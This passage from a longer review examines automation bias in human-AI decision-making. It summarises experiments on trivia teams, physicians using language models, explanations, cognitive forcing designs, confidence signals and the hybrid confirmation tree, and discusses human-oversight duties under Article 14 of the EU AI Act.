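A trivia competition shows how much teams can gain under good conditions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players competed in teams with 16 AI systems. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates before giving a final answer. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI teammate picked at random. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% teams would have scored by always choosing the better of the two AI answers.

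Gor and colleagues found that teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of cases and failed to adopt a correct one in 3.9%. Agreement misled teams more than a single suggestion did. When both AI teammates gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time. When one AI teammate repeated the team's own mistake, the team failed to adopt an available correct answer in 64.5% of cases.

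These teams had several advantages over a doctor with a diagnostic system. The question writers deliberately chose topics on which people and AI had different strengths. Players could watch the AI systems succeed and fail, and over the tournament they became better at choosing between conflicting suggestions. About half the time, they also had no answer of their own, or no confident one. A player who cannot remember a name usually realizes this and can sensibly defer to the AI, but a doctor who misreads a scan may feel sure of her answer.

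Conversation with a language model may also help people avoid its mistakes. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, which put it above both of those scores. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was right only 39% of the time alone, raised people's accuracy by 16 points.

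They then applied the same method to an experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanations but could not reply to it. On average, these pairs also did better than either the person or the AI alone. But on every question that the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. The pairs' advantage therefore depended on how often the AI was right, as the formula for team accuracy predicts.

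The difference between the two datasets suggests, but does not prove, that asking questions helps people catch errors, because the tasks, models and participants also differed. Automation bias was probably not the main remaining problem in the conversations with GPT-4o, since Riedl and Weidmann estimate that most switches from a right answer to a wrong one occurred despite correct advice. Some of these switches may be due to chance.

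People in the advice-only experiment also differed greatly in how much they deferred to the AI, so the best partner for one system may not be the best for another. For example, a trusting reviewer might be right 98% of the time when the advice is correct and 30% when it is wrong, while a sceptical reviewer might be right 88% and 75% of the time. With an AI that is right in half of all cases, the sceptic would be right 81.5% of the time and the trusting reviewer 64%. With an AI that is right in 90% of cases, the trusting reviewer would do better, at 91.2% against 86.7%, despite having far more automation bias.

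### Groups with an AI member

Groups make many important decisions, and each member may hold different evidence. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 81 teams a task in which the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong option. To find the right one, members had to share facts that only they knew. Some teams worked without AI, while others had a ChatGPT-based member that knew either all the facts or only some.

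Human-AI teams made better decisions than human teams when the AI had all the evidence, but not when it had only part of it. Teams whose AI had partial evidence mistrusted it, were critical of its contributions and made poor use of its information.

The experiment compared these teams with human teams, so it tests augmentation. An AI that already has all the facts might find the answer without the group. Teams with a partly informed AI had a greater need to collaborate, because the people and the AI held different evidence, but they gained no clear advantage from doing so. Automation bias does not explain that result, since their problem was closer to relying on the AI too little.

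### When the AI is far more accurate than the person checking it

As an AI improves, it makes fewer errors for a person to correct. If the AI is right 99% of the time, even a perfect checker can raise accuracy by only one percentage point. A checker who overrides correct answers can lower accuracy by far more, because there are 99 correct answers for every wrong one.

For the pair to beat the AI, the share of correct recommendations after which the person still gives a wrong answer must be less than

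$$1 - R_1 < R_0 \times \frac{1-a}{a}$$

The table applies this condition to the novice physicians. Its last column assumes that wrong advice does not lower their accuracy, so they would be right in 76.6% of the cases the AI gets wrong.

| AI's accuracy | Most errors they could make after correct advice | The same, if wrong advice did no harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 in 16 | 1 in 12 |
| 95% | 1 in 35 | 1 in 25 |
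| 99% | 1 in 180 | 1 in 130 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,830 | 1 in 1,300 |

In the experiment, novices erred after about one in every ten or eleven correct recommendations. Removing automation bias would relax the requirement only slightly. Even if bad advice never misled them, novices working with a 99% accurate AI would have to become about twelve times less likely to err after correct advice.

As the AI improves, people will probably not keep making the same errors. They may learn to accept nearly all of its advice, in which case $R_1$ approaches 100% and $R_0$ approaches zero. The pair is then about as accurate as the AI alone. This is better than if the person often overrode good advice, but the person no longer contributes to accuracy.

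She may also be unable to correct the assumed 76.6% of the AI's mistakes, since the errors a better AI still makes may be harder to catch. If she would get only 30% of those cases right alone, then with an AI that is 99% accurate she could correct at most one error in every 330 cases, even without automation bias.

People can keep a role by doing a different part of the work from the AI, such as collecting information it cannot obtain. *AutoAnalysis* found better results, by both standards, in experiments where people and AI divided the work to some extent. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so the division of work may not explain the better results.

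A human checker can also be worth having even when she lowers the team's accuracy, if the AI's mistakes are much more serious than hers. Suppose an AI screens 1,000 people for cancer and its only errors are 10 missed tumours. A doctor catches 5 of these but also sends 20 healthy people for unnecessary tests, so accuracy falls from 99% to 97.5%. If a missed tumour does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary test, total harm still falls from 100 units to 70. But if automation bias leads her to catch only 2 of the tumours and she still orders the 20 unnecessary tests, total harm is back to 100 units, and the hospital is paying for a check that doesn't reduce it.

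## What has been tried to reduce the bias

A remedy for automation bias should lead people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more of the right advice. Suppose it raises the share of correct decisions by $g$ when the advice is wrong and lowers it by $l$ when the advice is right. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, the remedy improves overall accuracy when

$$(1-a) \times g > a \times l$$

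If an AI is right 90% of the time, a one-point drop in users' accuracy when its advice is correct cancels a nine-point gain when its advice is wrong. Researchers therefore have to test a remedy on both correct and wrong advice to tell whether it is worth using.

### Warnings, training and a second person

Skitka's experiment comparing single students with pairs also tested whether training helps. She divided the 96 crews into three groups. She told the first group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and the second that they had to. The third group received the same order as the second, along with a lesson on how people over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

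| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
| --- | --- |
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with a lesson on the two errors | 2.59 |

The lesson cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training, but crews who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The order to verify had no significant effect without the lesson, and neither the prompt nor a second person helped. A companion NASA simulation with pairs of pilots also found the bias, but it included no pilots flying alone for comparison.

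Skitka reports that crews who had the lesson did better than crews who had the usual training and crews who were given only the order. Her averages support the first comparison. The gap in the second was smaller, at 0.72 errors, and could easily be due to chance if each group had 32 crews, so it is unclear how much the lesson added to the order.

None of these measures reduced omission errors. When the aid misses an event, there is no instruction to prompt a check, so the student has to keep watching the gauges while flying to catch it. The "Verify" prompt could not have helped, because it appeared only with instructions.

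In the Berlin life-support simulation, training in which the aid missed faults had the opposite effect, reducing omission errors but not commission errors. Each kind of training seems to have protected people mainly against the error it dealt with most directly.

Skitka gives no separate results for correct instructions, so it is unclear how often the warning led students to reject them. It probably did so rarely, because students could check an instruction at a glance and knew that the gauges were always right. A doctor who hears the same warning but has no quick way to check the AI's advice may discount all of it.

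The wording of a warning also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants in a medical task either how accurate an AI was or how likely it was to be wrong. Stressing the risk of error protected people from the AI's errors more than stressing accuracy did. Both descriptions carry the same information, since an AI that is 80% accurate has a 20% risk of error, so the risk wording must have made people warier. Warier people may also reject good advice.

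Longer training does not eliminate automation bias. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of AI training, but errors planted in the AI's advice still lowered their scores.

### Explanations

Designers often add explanations to AI advice so that users can judge it for themselves. For example, a program that detects fake hotel reviews might highlight the words that most influenced its verdict. Schemmer and colleagues describe two opposed hypotheses about how explanations affect automation bias.

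There are two hypotheses about how explaining an AI's advice affects users. The first is that explanations expose errors, because users might judge the advice by the reasoning behind it. Over time, explanations could also teach users where the AI tends to go wrong. The second is that people see an explanation as a sign of competence, so they trust the AI more and check it less. Psychologists had already found that people's explanations persuade listeners even when the explanations are wrong.

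An influential study by Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave the second hypothesis some support. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, with help from an AI. Bansal and colleagues had expected people to reject advice when its explanation made no sense. According to Schemmer and colleagues, some explanations instead increased "blind" trust, in which people follow an AI without considering whether it is trustworthy.

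Schemmer and colleagues then ran a small pre-test with 41 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The AI's verdict was wrong for half of the reviews. In those cases, the 20 people who saw no explanation switched from a right answer to a wrong one 11% of the time, and the 21 who saw highlighted words as an explanation did so 17% of the time.

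This difference, about half a switch per person, was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Schemmer and colleagues calculated that a proper test would need at least 257 people in each group. The pre-test also does not fit the second hypothesis very well, because people with explanations did not trust the AI more. Some found the task or the AI's input hard to understand, and one called the input "arbitrary and not trustworthy".

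The experiment on car prices by Matschak and colleagues was much larger, with 200 participants who each judged 12 cars. The AI's advice was right half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car contributed to the AI's answer. Afterwards, everyone rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the result.

Matschak and colleagues used these ratings to estimate several links between perceived transparency and negative consultations. In the table, a positive number means that people who found the AI more transparent switched from right to wrong more often.

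| Link | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility shifted to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

On this account, both hypotheses are right. Understanding the AI's reasoning helps people catch its errors, but it also makes them trust the AI more and feel less responsible, and these two effects together outweigh the benefit.

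The evidence for this account is weaker than the table suggests. Only the explanations were randomly assigned, so people who felt they understood the AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. Their ratings of transparency and competence were also so closely correlated (0.77) that the two are hard to separate. The protective effect also depends on adjusting for trust and responsibility. Before that adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more negative consultations.

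The explanations had little measurable effect. The correlation between seeing them and making negative consultations was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The correlation with positive consultations was 0.039.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance without helping people recognise good advice. But the total association between transparency and positive consultations was +0.174, almost the same as for negative consultations. People who found the AI transparent seem to have followed it more whether it was right or wrong. The extra reliance is harmful when the AI is wrong half the time, but it could be useful with a more accurate one.

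Explanations may work better when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. Highlighting words in a hotel review does not save that effort, since the reader still has to decide whether the words are a sign of fraud. A contract summary that links each claim to its source sentence might. *AI Watchdog* also describes a tool that splits a data analysis into steps and assumptions that users can edit, which made the results easier to verify.

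### Making people decide first

Another approach makes people think about a question before they accept the AI's answer. Designers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt their first impressions.

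*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test. 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants worked without the AI, while others saw its advice and an explanation straight away.

The forcing functions took three forms. One group had to decide before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, another waited 30 seconds for the advice, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures for correct advice can be calculated from the other two rows because a quarter of the questions came with wrong advice.

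| Questions | No AI | Advice with an explanation | Advice with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people with forcing followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately. Forcing prevented almost half the harm from wrong advice, but people without AI still did much better on these questions.

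The implied loss is about 5 points on questions where the AI was right. By the rule at the start of this section, gaining 19 points when the AI is wrong and losing 5 when it is right improves overall accuracy only if the AI is less than about 79% accurate. With a 95% accurate AI, the same gain and loss would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. These estimates are rough, because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance. Still, the experiment found no significant difference over all questions, so there is clearer evidence that forcing changed which mistakes people made than that it changed how many they made.

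The three forms of forcing did equally well, within the margin of error, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second delay. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chooses an interface by user ratings could end up with more automation bias.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who take little pleasure in effortful thinking. If this holds elsewhere, forcing designs may be least effective for the people who are least inclined to check the AI's advice.

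Matschak and colleagues recommend that people record a judgement before they see an AI's explanation. Participants in their experiment committed to an answer first, yet they still changed a correct answer to a wrong one about once for every six pieces of wrong advice. Deciding first can also make people keep a wrong answer when the AI is right, as may have happened with the novice physicians who saw the AI's advice only after the scan.

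### Signals about each case

An interface could show how confident the AI is in each answer, so that people know which advice to be more wary of. Buçinca and colleagues tried this by adding a confidence percentage to the explanation whenever the simulated AI was uncertain. The percentage made no significant difference.

A stronger signal worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each of 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained serious planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

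Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who received the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with faulty recommendations, it averaged about 15 points per case. The trial's abstract reports only one score for all six cases, so it is unclear whether the signals lowered scores when the recommendations were sound. The physicians also received both signals together, so either could have produced the gain.

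The planted errors may have made the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was little reason to expect the three rating models to share them. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models may make it too. If all three rating models miss a rare drug interaction, the physician sees a green light next to a dangerous recommendation. The light is also an automated cue, and she could rely on it just as she might on the original advice.

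False alarms are a further problem when errors are rare. Suppose a red light appears for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, about eight in nine red lights are correct. If only 2% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 16 correct red lights and 98 false ones. A physician who finds that six out of seven warnings are mistaken will probably start to ignore them.

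### Replacing advice with independent judgements

One way to prevent people from deferring to AI advice is not to show it to them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure that does this, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

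Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, which held more than 41,000 decisions on topics such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the risk that an offender will be rearrested. They worked out what the tree would have decided by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average gain of 4.45 points.

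The reason has little to do with automation bias. The person's first answer differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. The table shows how often each procedure reached the right answer in those cases, calculated from the published rates.

| Disagreements per 100 cases | Right with AI advice | Right with the tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right: 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| AI wrong: 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
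| All: 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who received advice adopted only 34% of the AI's good corrections but resisted 80% of its bad ones. The second person in the tree sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and opposed it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The tree therefore lets through more of the AI's errors than advice does. It still performs better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases and people are reluctant to change their minds. It mainly reduces under-reliance.

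The tree detected more positives, such as cancers or deepfakes, in every dataset, but it was better at recognising negatives in only half of them. A hospital concerned about missing cancers may still prefer it.

For yes-or-no questions, the tree gives the answer that at least two of the three judges would choose. If $p$ is each person's accuracy, $a$ is the AI's accuracy and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

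$$T = p^2 + 2p(1-p)a$$

The novice physicians in the lung-scan experiment were right 76.6% of the time. With a 90% accurate AI, the tree would reach 90.9% accuracy, compared with the earlier estimate of 86.9% for the same physicians with advice. It would slightly outperform the AI alone and so achieve complementarity, but it loses that advantage once the AI is more than about 91% accurate. The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic, since people in the datasets often made the same mistakes as the AI.

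The main drawback is that the tree needed a second person in about a fifth to a half of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the gain may come from this extra labour. A fairer comparison would give the advice system the same number of hours of human work, for example by asking a colleague to review cases in which the physician overrules the AI.

The tree's results also depend on who breaks the ties. Low performers gained 17 points more from the tree than from advice when the tie-breaker was a high performer. With a low performer as tie-breaker, people at every level did slightly worse with the tree than with advice. Berger and colleagues suggest using junior staff for first judgements and saving senior experts for disagreements.

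The tree also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all on hotel reviews. People without AI were right only 51% of the time on those reviews, so they were essentially guessing and added nothing as tie-breakers.

Because Berger and colleagues reconstructed the tree from old data, nobody in the study worked as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might guess which answer came from the AI. The procedure also suits only tasks with a fixed set of answers. Two people who separately summarize a contract will not produce the same text as a language model, so somebody would have to decide what counts as agreement.

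### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, who develop these systems, must supply them in a way that helps human overseers stay alert to the risk of trusting the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system.

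In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found no explanation in the legislative record for why it names only automation bias.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's updated text shows no change to the wording of Article 14.

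According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a broader duty already in force requires providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. An employer could meet part of this duty with a course on automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that Article 14 puts the duty of awareness only on providers. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control workload, training and who answers for mistakes. They argue that deployers share the duty because another article requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained people.

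They also fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They think a notice would not be enough, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. But a regulator would find it hard to prove a failure, because one wrong decision rarely shows that an overseer was biased, and in areas such as fair hiring, people may disagree about which decision was right. Expert witnesses could look for signs of inattention, such as approvals only seconds apart.

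The law could also lead providers to overcorrect. To show compliance, a provider might make its system express doubt about nearly everything. Overseers would then reject more good advice, which would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. Skitka's pairs, who watched the same screen, did no better than single students. Separate checks should work better because neither person can leave the work to the other, but both will still know that the system has reported a match. The confirmation tree avoids this problem by hiding the AI's answer.

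There is limited evidence that making people aware of automation bias reduces it. Skitka's lesson, the most direct test, reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message said afterwards that such a message was not enough to act on, so they knew the right rule but did not follow it. If Article 14 leads to practical training, it may prevent some errors. A permanent on-screen reminder would be cheaper for providers, but it would closely resemble the "Verify" prompt, which had no significant effect.
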